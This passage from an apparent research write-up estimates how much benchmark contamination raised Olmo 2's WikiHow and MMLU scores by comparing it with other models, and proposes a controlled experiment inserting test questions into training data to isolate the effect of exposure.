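Olmo 2 scored 4.3 points higher on the matched items than on WikiHow items overall. The seven other models in the comparison scored between 0.5 and 2.6 points higher, with an average of about 1.6. Easier items should raise every model's score, so comparing Olmo 2 with the others helps separate memory from difficulty. By this comparison, the copies added roughly 0.6 points to Olmo 2's score on the WikiHow items. The estimate is uncertain because there were about 1,300 matched items, so chance could explain much of the difference, and the other models may have trained on some of the same pages.

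On MMLU, all ten models in the comparison did better on questions found in Olmo 2's training data than on the rest. The gap was 8.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.2 for Olmo 2 7B and 5.4 for Mistral 7B. Llama's training data is closed, and its gap alone might have looked like strong evidence of memorisation. But Olmo 2, which certainly trained on text containing those questions, had a smaller gap. The questions may be easier, or they may be so common online that every developer collected them. A useful next step would be to test Olmo 1 on the same questions, since its data contained almost none of them.

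Open data also allows researchers to change one factor at a time, as Bordt and colleagues did when they inserted test questions into OLMo-7B's training data. Researchers could separate the effect of data from that of size by training a small and a large model on each of two corpora, one with the test questions and one without, and keeping the rest of the training the same. At each size, the difference between the two models' scores would be the effect of exposure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could run this experiment on their own models, but outsiders cannot because they do not have the training data.
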